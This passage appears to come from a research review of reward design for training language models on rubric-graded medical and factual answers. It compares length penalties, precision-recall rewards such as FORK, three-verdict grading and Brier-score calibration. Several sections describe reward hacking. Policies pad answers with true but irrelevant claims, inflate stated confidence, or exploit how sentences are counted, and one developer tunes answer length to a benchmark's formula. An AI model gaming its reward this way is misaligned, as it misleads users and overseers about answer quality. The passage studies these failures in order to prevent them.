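The method is hard to extend to the questions developers use rubrics for. Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts whenever reviewers repeatedly disagreed about the minimal answer. Physicians would probably disagree about the shortest sufficient answer to a message about a feverish baby, and the right length also depends on what the parent already knows. For such questions, a developer could instead judge whether each sentence of the answer is correct and needed, though this takes much more work than counting characters.

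On a difficult test, the credit for brevity can make up much of a low score. An empty answer that triggered no negative items would gain 12 points from the formula on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score was only 20.2. In practice, an empty answer would trigger some negative items, such as failing to send a patient to emergency care. Zhao and colleagues partly guard against this problem by giving no points to any answer with a safety-critical error, whatever its length. If that rule did not apply, an empty answer to one of their laboratory cases would still earn about 0.10, while their ten models scored between 0.18 and 0.45 before adjustment. Starting the penalty at the reference length and giving no credit below it would remove the problem.

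### Writing to suit the charge

Once a benchmark penalizes length, developers have a reason to find the length that scores best. OpenAI notes that its prompts omit the details of the penalty. That prevents a model from adapting to the formula during the test, but developers know the formula and can adapt the model beforehand.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe doing this openly in *MDIA*. MDIA, a system from the company TietAI, passes each medical case through several components built on Google's Gemini models, including one that writes the final answer and one that checks it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested it on the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional and sorted its answers by length.

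| Length in characters | Average rubric score |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | 0.71 |

If these are scores before adjustment, the length penalty reverses the order of the two longer bands. At the Professional rate, a 2,500-character answer falls from 0.68 to about 0.67, and a 4,500-character answer falls from 0.71 to about 0.64. Cruz and Rey-Blanco chose a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. They told the writing component to cut filler and long introductions, but never drug names, doses, time limits or warning signs.

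The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score under GPT-5.4, the benchmark's own grader, rose by about 1 point, from 0.6166 to 0.6272. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the length penalty by 4.7 points. If the reported scores include that penalty, as the paper implies, the shorter answers must have lost about 3.6 points on the rubric itself, so the cuts removed more than padding, despite the instruction to keep all the content. The paper's table of versions also suggests this loss, since the score under a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 0.6771 to 0.6585, although a footnote gives those two figures in the opposite order. Each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so none of these changes is certain.

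Some of the lost points may have come from items that a clinician in a hurry would rather skip, in which case the length penalty worked as intended. But Cruz and Rey-Blanco chose the length by its effect on the score, and their results don't include clinicians' opinions of the two versions.

They attribute the poor scores of answers under 2,000 characters to missing clinical facts. The cases may also differ, since more than a third of the benchmark consists of attempts to provoke a bad answer, and these may draw short refusals. Whatever the cause, the 2.9 points that a 1,000-character answer gains for brevity are far too few to offset the 21 points by which the shortest band trailed the next one. On this version of the benchmark, a developer who cut substance to shorten answers would lose far more points from missed items than they gained for brevity.

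## Scoring precision as well as coverage

A length penalty counts only characters, so it lowers the score by the same amount for a warning about heart valves as for an equally long line of reassurance. A judge can instead read each sentence and decide whether it is correct and whether the reader needs it. The share of sentences that pass both tests is the answer's precision.

An item-counting reward measures only recall, because it divides by the rubric's total weight, which is the same whatever the policy writes. Precision divides by the amount of content in the answer. If five of an answer's ten sentences are correct and needed, its precision is 0.5, and adding five useless sentences lowers it to 0.33. Scoring precision therefore penalizes padding even when no rubric item forbids it.

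### Supported facts and needed facts

Early precision metrics penalized false statements rather than padding. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. The metric ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or often declining to answer. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested this in motor-racing strategy and weather, where a complete list of the relevant facts was available. The models' ranking inverted when the score also required coverage.

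Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found the same weakness in training. A policy rewarded only for factual precision wrote much shorter answers, since an answer with one correct fact scores as high as one with fifty. Rewarding detail as well still lets a policy raise its score with correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then adding many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore gave extra reward to answers that a judge preferred to the original model's on quality and relevance.

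That extra term may be too weak. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward and found that the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies. They were at least as common in the output of other methods that produced long answers, so the result shows that the reward is flawed but doesn't show that the model learned to exploit it.

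*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each claim, which stops a policy from filling its answer with doubtful claims. A claim then raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds the penalty. But a true claim adds the same reward whether or not the reader needs it.

### A claim-level reward for clinical notes

In some tasks, checking for support is nearly enough. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. GPT-4o first listed the claims in each conversation. During training, it also extracted the claims from each note the policy wrote. Recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains, and precision is the share of the note's claims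 that the conversation supports. The reward is ten times their harmonic mean:

$$r = 10 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On the test conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. Both also rose on a second collection that the policy had not seen in training. GPT-5 compared the notes separately, because the same evaluator had supplied both the reward and these scores. It preferred the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, but showed almost no preference on factuality.

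Jhaveri and colleagues also tried giving no reward to any note whose harmonic mean fell below 0.6. Final scores were about the same, but training needed two passes over the data instead of three.

This reward doesn't measure whether a claim is needed. If the note repeated a patient's remark about the car park, that claim would count as precise. This matters little for notes, because a policy can't make one much longer without inventing something, but a policy answering an open question could add true statements indefinitely and keep a precision of 1.

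### How FORK scores an answer

Ryu and colleagues designed a reward called FORK that requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary. The rubric determines what counts as necessary. A language model splits the answer into units of about a sentence, and the judge marks the rubric items as usual. For each item the answer meets, the judge then identifies the units that contain the required content. An item about the whole answer, such as its tone or something it avoids, is not matched to any particular unit.

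Each item has one point of credit to divide equally among its units. If $K_j$ units match item $j$, each receives $1/K_j$, and the credit of unit $i$ is the sum of its shares:

$$c_i = \sum_{j\ \text{matched by}\ i} \frac{1}{K_j}$$

If four sentences meet the same item, each gets a quarter of a point, while a sentence that is the only one to meet two items gets two points. The items' weights don't affect this credit, so a sentence that meets a trivial item gets as much as one that meets a vital one.

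The judge next sees the units with their credits, but not the rubric, and sets a threshold for this answer. The threshold can be low for a question that calls for a list, since the credit spreads over many units, but it needs to be higher for a question that a few points can answer. A unit with no credit never passes. In the same step, the judge removes any passing unit that only repeats an earlier one. The published formula omits this removal and counts every unit at or above the threshold as necessary.

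A separate check covers facts. One false claim makes the whole unit incorrect, and the judge's instructions provide a verdict of "uncertain" for claims it can't confirm. With $N_i$ equal to 1 for a necessary unit, $C_i$ equal to 1 for a correct one, and $n$ units in total,

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i \qquad\qquad r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary item-counting reward. The second formula is TREC's weighted harmonic mean. Ryu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for their main medical results, which puts much less emphasis on recall than TREC did.

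### A worked example

Suppose the patient who asked about the blood-thinning drug gets a four-unit reply, and the judge scores it with the earlier ten-item rubric. The third unit is wrong because aspirin affects clotting for days.

| Unit | Item matched | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop the drug five days before the operation." | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| "Check this plan with your surgical team." | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
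| "Avoid aspirin too, since it thins the blood for about an hour." | 6 | 1 | Yes | No |
| "So take none of the drug in the last five days." | 1 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

The answer also meets item 5 (not suggesting a double dose), but that item applies to the answer as a whole, and the table does not include the credit for it.

The example shows why the removal step matters. The first and last units have the same credit, so a threshold of 0.5 or less keeps both, and a higher one discards both, including the most important instruction in the answer. Only a judge that compares the two units can keep the first and remove the last.

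Two of the four units are both necessary and correct, so precision is 0.50. The answer meets four of ten items, so recall is 0.40. The next table gives the reward with $\beta = 1$ for this answer and three edited versions.

| Version | Recall (standard reward) | Precision | FORK reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Repetition deleted | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Repetition deleted, error corrected | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
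| Repetition and false sentence deleted | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The standard reward gives no credit for the first two improvements, while FORK rewards both. But if a policy can't correct the error, FORK doesn't reward it for deleting the error instead. The false sentence still warns about a painkiller that thins the blood, so it earns item 6, and losing that item would lower the reward more than the gain in precision would raise it.

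FORK also changes the benefit of guessing. Suppose the focused answer from the first section, which meets five of the ten items, has five units, all necessary and correct. It scores 0.67. Adding five sentences that each have a 30% chance of matching a new item brings both the expected number of useful units and the expected number of items met to 6.5 out of 10, for an expected score of 0.65. The same guesses raised the standard reward from 0.50 to 0.65. In this example, a guess must have more than a one-in-three chance of matching to raise the expected score. With $\beta = 1.25$, the focused answer scores 0.62, so the five guesses again raise the expected score, to 0.65.

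### Results on medical questions

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with FORK and with several alternatives. GPT-5.4 used the rubric to measure recall and precision. It also compared each policy's answers to the untrained model's, this time without the rubric, following Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for such comparisons.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Length in characters |
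|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Standard, two generic items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Standard, heavier absence-based items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision, with necessity judged directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
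| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Compared with the standard reward, FORK lost 3.2 points of recall, more than doubled precision and cut the length by 62%. The win rate was 3.1% with the standard reward and 68.0% with FORK. The paper's abstract understates this improvement because it gives the original reward's win rate as 10.6%, which is the figure for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new items throughout training by comparing the policy's answers with the untrained model's. On HealthBench, the win rate was 7.1% with the standard reward and 74.1% with FORK, but the abstract again understates the improvement by starting from OnlineRubrics' 22.1%.

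Training with FORK didn't make the model more accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the untrained model, 3.77 after training with the standard reward and 4.81 after training with FORK. FORK's answers beat the untrained model's because they were more complete (5.73 against 4.83) and safer (6.06 against 5.46), though less concise.

A much simpler reward, "overall preference", produced a policy that won 65.4% of the final comparisons, nearly as many as FORK's. For this reward, the judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model, taking coverage, correctness and necessity into account, and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy's recall was five points lower than FORK's, so FORK's main advantage over it is coverage.

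The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With different instructions, FORK's win rate was 84.8%, the overall preference reached 80.8%, and the version that judged necessity directly rose from 44.0% to 84.6%. A variant that wrote a separate list of precision criteria for each prompt before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK's lead over other rewards with a precision term is therefore uncertain.

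In science, FORK with $\beta = 1.25$ won 61.5% of comparisons, and the standard reward won 38.6%. On ResearchQA, which tests scholarly questions, FORK won 67.1% to 16.1%, but its recall was lower, at 58.9 compared with 64.4. ProRubric, which gives credit for groups of items instead of single ones, also lost coverage on that test. Both rewards seem to discourage some of the breadth that a literature review needs.

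### Why items against padding hardly helped

A developer can try to reward precision without a new formula by adding an item that forbids padding. Ryu and colleagues tried this with two generic items. One required every part of the response to be needed, "with nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough", and the other required every claim to be correct. The win rate rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, and answers still averaged 8,457 characters.

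The likely reason is that each item is scored pass or fail on the whole answer. One needless sentence fails the first item, and thirty more don't lower the score any further. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group contain some padding, they all fail, and the item doesn't affect which answers the update reinforces. But precision falls with each needless sentence, so an answer with ten scores higher than one with thirty.

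The items' small share of the reward adds to the problem. If they had average weight in a rubric of about 30 items, the two would make up 6% of the reward, and a policy could make up for missing both by meeting two others.

Raising the weights of absence-based items didn't solve the problem either. A language model could set these weights at several times the rubric's highest original weight, yet answers stayed above 9,000 characters. Most of these items forbid a particular mistake, and an answer can avoid all of those mistakes and still repeat itself for pages. The items are also all-or-nothing, so a heavier weight raises the penalty for the first breach but adds none for later ones.

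Answers met 40.4% of absence-based items before training, 37.2% after training with the standard reward and 34.0% after training with the two generic items. With FORK at $\beta = 1.25$, the share rose to 42.9%, although FORK gave these items no special weight.

A generic item can be useful. The fixed item that Liu and colleagues added to the plain sum raised the appropriateness score, though probably in part because it resembled the criteria used for that score.

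### Combining the two scores

When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean of precision and recall with a plain average, their policy reached a precision of 55.3 but a recall of only 26.2. FORK with $\beta = 1$ had a precision of 53.2 and a recall of 32.5.

An average gives equal weight to a point of precision and a point of recall. The policy therefore raises precision, which it can do just by leaving things out, whereas raising recall requires it to produce something that matches the rubric. The harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever score is lower. A small gain in recall is worth $\beta^2 (P/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in precision. At the untrained model's average precision of 46.6 and recall of 22.6, that is about 4.3 times as much when $\beta$ is 1.

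Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 brought recall to 35.8, level with recall under the standard reward, but lowered precision to 49.0. Raising it to 2 lowered precision to 43.6 without improving recall further. The paper's statement that FORK preserves coverage is therefore based on the result at $\beta = 1.25$, while the 68.0% win rate comes from $\beta = 1$.

The harmonic mean also has a weakness when recall is low. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, while training a 27-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a bank's referral programme. They split past replies by human operators into claims and kept those that the bank's documents or records supported. Coverage measured how well the model's answer reproduced these claims. Precision measured how well the evidence the model had looked up supported the claims in its answer.

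| Reward | Text answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules | Responses that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Harmonic mean | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Coverage alone produced responsive answers that were mostly unreliable. Precision alone led the model to give short replies or leave parts of the request unanswered. The harmonic mean fell between the two, but Stoianov and colleagues still considered the error rate too high. They replaced it with

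$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where $p$ is precision and $c$ is coverage. Suppose precision is 0.7 and coverage is 0.2. Raising precision to 0.8 adds 0.009 to the harmonic mean and 0.044 to the new formula, so the incentive to remove an unsupported claim is nearly five times as strong. With the rest of the reward unchanged, the switch lowered the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%, and the share that addressed the customer's need rose slightly.

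The final model, which was also penalised for errors that human reviewers had found, served real customers. In a nine-day randomised trial, professional assessors found critical errors in 0.9% of the conversations they reviewed from this model, and in 2.8% of those from a version that kept the harmonic mean but rewarded imitation of the operators' style instead of coverage. The two rewards differed in other ways, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. In a later test with 17,745 conversations, the final model closed 80.8% without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the bank's older scripted system.

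These results show that a reward dominated by precision can work in a larger model under human review. They are less informative about padding, because precision here means support from evidence. A separate check penalised misleading extra detail.

### Wrong, missing and correct

FORK needs several judgments about every sentence. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, made a smaller change that keeps the list of items and gives the judge a third verdict. A correct treatment of an item earns +1, a missing one 0, and a wrong one −1. The reward is the average over all $m$ items:

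$$r = \frac{\text{number correct} - \text{number wrong}}{m}$$

Under the usual yes-or-no marking, a wrong dose and no dose both score zero, so guessing carries no penalty. With three verdicts, a guess raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, the same break-even point as in the nursing exam. The rubric writer also doesn't have to predict the likely mistakes, because the judge can recognise a wrong answer from an item that describes only the right one.

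Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model once with yes-or-no marking and once with three verdicts, using the same items in both runs. Three language models had proposed the items independently, and another model had kept only those that all three supported. The model trained with three verdicts scored 36.40 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 32.71 for the one trained with yes-or-no marking. Its answers were also shorter over the last tenth of training, averaging 4,738 tokens instead of 5,223.

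Both runs had the same length penalty, so it alone doesn't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer answer gains less once its errors lose marks. But the effect on length was modest. A true sentence that matches no item still loses no marks unless it breaches one of two general items on factual correctness and appropriateness. At four characters per token, the shorter answers still averaged about 19,000 characters. The run with three verdicts also had slightly more answers cut off at the length limit, 556 against 510.

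The scale can give the same score to answers that differ in safety. With three items, an answer that gets two right and one wrong scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. An answer that gets one right and omits the other two also scores (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. If the wrong item is a drug dose, the second answer is clearly safer. Deducting two points for a wrong item instead of one would lower the first answer's score to 0, but it would also make the policy more reluctant to answer.

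Zhu and colleagues' full method breaks ties when all eight answers in a group have the same reward. A judge compares the answers in pairs, once in each order, and the update uses only the preferences that hold in both orders. In one case, a question asked for a radiation dose rate of 2.14 millirem per hour. One answer gave that rate. The other calculated 2.136, but labelled it as a rate per second and multiplied by 3,600 to get 7,690 per hour. The item judge marked all seven items correct for both answers, and only the paired comparison caught the error. Having three verdicts to choose from doesn't prevent this kind of error if the judge marks an item correct just because the right number appears somewhere in the answer.

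The paired comparison would rarely break a tie between an answer with one error and an answer with two omissions, because it runs only when every answer in the group has the same score. It produced a usable preference in 90 of 847 tied groups. Adding it raised the HealthBench Hard score to 38.98 and shortened answers late in training to 4,481 tokens.

Training with yes-or-no marking or with three verdicts badly damaged the model's ability to follow explicit instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests that ability, fell from 87.25 before training to 45.29 with yes-or-no marking and 44.36 with three verdicts. With the paired comparisons, it fell to 74.68. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, so chance could explain part of any of these differences.

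### When the rubric misses something useful

FORK can discourage useful content that the rubric's author didn't think of. In the surgery example, no item mentions mechanical heart valves, so a sentence telling patients who have them to call their cardiologist before stopping the drug gets no credit and can't count as necessary. Adding it to the focused answer lowers precision from 1 to 5/6 and the reward from 0.67 to 0.63, or about four points out of 100. The standard reward would have stayed the same, and OpenAI's length penalty would have taken off less than half a point. Gaps in the rubric do more harm under FORK than under the other two rewards. In Ryu and colleagues' runs, the average completeness rating still rose, but it could have risen even if a few warnings were missing.

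Judging necessity without the rubric is also difficult. Ryu and colleagues compared their five candidate judges with frontier models and found correlations for necessity between 0.35 and 0.58. The judge they chose had a correlation of 0.53 for necessity and 0.70 for factual correctness. They introduced the credit system because of this weakness.

To test the system, they removed units from 40 of the untrained model's answers, starting with those the system had labelled unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone, whereas it fell steadily when a judge chose directly which units to remove. This shows that the labels are consistent with the rubric, but not that readers could do without the removed text, because removing a sentence that matches no item shouldn't lower a score that counts items.

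A policy might also learn to exploit how FORK counts units. Precision depends on the number of units, not their length, so adding a needless clause to a necessary sentence may not lower precision. The policy would then write longer, denser sentences instead of padding its answer with separate ones. The factual check limits this somewhat, because one false clause makes the whole unit fail.

FORK also takes a lot of compute. Each answer needs at least five language model requests to split it, mark the items, match them to units, set the threshold and check the facts. Three passes over 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt each time, produce about 600,000 answers, which need at least about 3 million requests. Three-way marking needs no more requests than yes-or-no marking.

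Apart from the customer-support system, most of the evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, whose answers were graded by other models. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with their full method, and its HealthBench Hard score rose from 9.46 to 33.17. There was no comparison run with yes-or-no marking, so the result doesn't show how much the third verdict contributes at that size. Two medical experts checked a sample of the rubric items but did not grade the trained models' answers.

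## Telling a thorough or uncertain answer from a padded one

A reward that treats every sentence outside the rubric as padding penalizes useful content that the rubric omits, and one that penalizes every "perhaps" also penalizes warranted doubt when the evidence is weak. Judging length and hedging therefore requires a standard that doesn't depend on the rubric. Extra text is legitimate if the person who asked would understand less or make a worse decision without it, and a hedge is legitimate if it tells them how likely the answer is to be right.

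### What the reader would lose

The simplest check is to delete a passage and ask what the reader loses. Borisov and colleagues used a strict version to write YapBench's reference answers, in which removing any token should make the answer wrong or unclear. That standard suits short factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. For a longer answer, a judge can delete one paragraph at a time and count it as padding if they can't name anything the reader would then get wrong, miss or fail to understand.

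This test can identify a useful point that the rubric's author forgot. In an invented case, a tenant who moved out eleven weeks ago asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit because of a worn carpet. The rubric has items on normal wear, photographs and an itemised bill. One answer adds that the local deposit scheme accepts disputes only within three months. No item mentions a deadline, so FORK would count that sentence as padding. Without it, the tenant could miss a deadline two weeks away and lose the money. The judge should therefore see the tenant's message but not the rubric. The developer can then add an item for any useful point that was missing.

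The deletion test has limits. If an answer gives the deadline twice, deleting either copy loses no information, so the judge has to delete one and then retest the other. A judge who imagines a typical reader may also delete a warning that matters to one reader in fifty. Ryu and colleagues also found that judges differ considerably over which sentences are necessary.

A reader should also be able to follow all the advice together, allowing for exceptions and conditions. This test catches an answer that tells a patient both to stop a drug and to keep taking it. It misses an answer that lists fifteen compatible tasks for one evening, unless the judge also considers time. It also misses contradictions between separate conversations, because each reply could be consistent by itself. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes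 two people who sent very similar accounts of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

### Which possibility is likelier

An answer that offers several possibilities should rank them and explain what would decide between them. "It could be an allergy, an infection or your new soap" does neither. "The soap is the most likely cause, so stop using it for a week, and see a doctor if the rash is still there" gives the reader a best guess and a way to test it. But a policy can imitate this form by attaching made-up percentages or suggesting a check that would give the same result whichever possibility were true.

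Invented confidence percentages are hard to spot in a single answer, but comparing many answers can reveal them because they don't vary with real uncertainty. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* compared twelve models, the newest from 2024. Their stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong, and no model had a gap of more than 6 points. These figures would have given a doctor almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

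Expressions of uncertainty can also vary for the wrong reasons. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Jackson and colleagues found that models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. A developer can test whether a model's hedging depends on the grading rule by changing only that rule and keeping the questions fixed. The *A²Search* experiment did this in training, and the model listed fewer candidate answers when the penalty for wrong ones was higher.

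These comparisons need many questions with known answers, so they can't show whether a particular hedge is honest. A model can also do well on them without helping readers identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. For example, if a model is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average but is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Why honest confidence scores best

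A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

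$$(q - a)^2$$

Suppose a model estimates, correctly, that its answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model does best by stating 70%. For any true probability $p$, the expected penalty is

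$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first part depends only on how uncertain the answer is. The second part is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and it is zero when $q = p$. The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $a$, then with $p = 0.7$ the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would reward false certainty.

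A bare list of possibilities has no $q$ to put into the formula. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer that gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. If the patient turns out to have only pneumonia, the average squared error over the three is 0.25. The error would be 0.02 if the answer had given pneumonia 80% and the others 10% each, and 0.49 if it had given tuberculosis 80% and the others 10% each. Without the percentages, a grader can record only that the list included pneumonia, which is true of all three answers. If the grader assigned one third to each possibility in a bare list, the score would be the same whichever of the three turned out to be right.

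### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the Brier score into a training reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence. It earns 1 point if the answer is correct, and the Brier penalty is subtracted whether or not it is. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct, along with an honest confidence.

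Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score, another common rule, penalizes errors so heavily that an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.07. That is less than the 0 a model would get for an answer that is sure to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence.

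Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions. Each question came with several paragraphs, two of which were needed to answer it. The researchers removed neither, one or both of those two, so the model often lacked evidence. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

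| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tasks it halved the error compared with ordinary training, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

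The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

Puri and colleagues extended the method to lists. The model had to give exactly three different answers, and the reward was the number of correct ones minus the average Brier penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 descriptions of patients, many of whom had more than one plausible diagnosis. Its lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 in three separate attempts by a model trained to give one. But its first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so it may suit readers who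 want to consider alternatives but not those who will act on the first diagnosis.

The lists did worse on questions with missing evidence. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was on the list for fewer than 30% of the questions. To be accurate, the confidences have to leave some probability for "none of these".

Long answers are harder because each claim needs its own confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* first tried a reward for correct claims plus a Brier term for each claim. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 90%, whether or not the claims were true. This is unsurprising given the incentives. If every claim has an 84% chance of being right, stating 95% instead lowers the expected reward by only 0.012 per claim, while replacing a false claim with a true one raises the reward by at least one point.

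That joint reward also encourages padding. With $z$ equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and the charge of 0.6 per claim from the main experiments, each claim earns

$$z + 1 - (z - q)^2 - 0.6$$

A false claim stated with 0% confidence therefore earns 0.4 points. Rewarding honest confidence does not prevent padding if the reward exceeds the penalty for adding a claim.

Training confidence separately worked better. Another language model corrected the confidences in sample answers without changing the claims, and the policy learned to prefer the corrected versions. GRPO then rewarded true claims, with the words expressing confidence excluded from the updates. On a set of varied factual questions, 84.4% of the final model's claims were correct. In a random pair of one true and one false claim, the true claim had the higher confidence about 67% of the time, compared with 62% after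 the best joint training and 50% for confidences assigned at random. The confidences are therefore useful for deciding which claims to drop, but still a weak guide to whether any particular claim is true.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can teach this. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, GRPO hardly helped the model separate true claims from false ones, even when it trained only confidence, whereas *LoVeC* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced strong calibration on long factual answers. Both papers deal with claims that a checker can mark true or false, which leaves out much of what people ask for advice about.

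### How readers respond to length and doubt

A model's calibrated confidence helps readers only if the answer conveys it, and length can interfere with that. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with an expression of doubt, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, but the effect of length depends as much on how people read as on the model.

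Hedged wording can improve decisions while making answers less popular. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which hedges like "I'm not sure, but" made people's own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the model and their willingness to act on its answer. A model trained only on what users like could learn to drop hedges that help them.

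The way an answer marks uncertainty also matters, because detailed markings can reassure readers who should be checking it. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the model more often, without making them better at finding its mistakes. Marking uncertainty on the relations between facts led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

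There is little evidence for an ideal length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems. Participants recognised a wrong answer an estimated 54% of the time when it was medium-length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. Only seven of the answers were wrong, an average of two or three per length, so differences between the problems could explain the result. The longest answer was 150 words, far shorter than the padded medical answers described earlier.

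Readers' satisfaction is a poor guide to their understanding. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) found that jargon made explanations more satisfying but harder to understand, because people assumed it filled a gap. Padding that sounds technical could satisfy readers for the same reason. Experts are better judges of content. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. The comparison covered 3,500 responses and included accuracy and completeness, but it didn't isolate the effect of length or test what patients did next.

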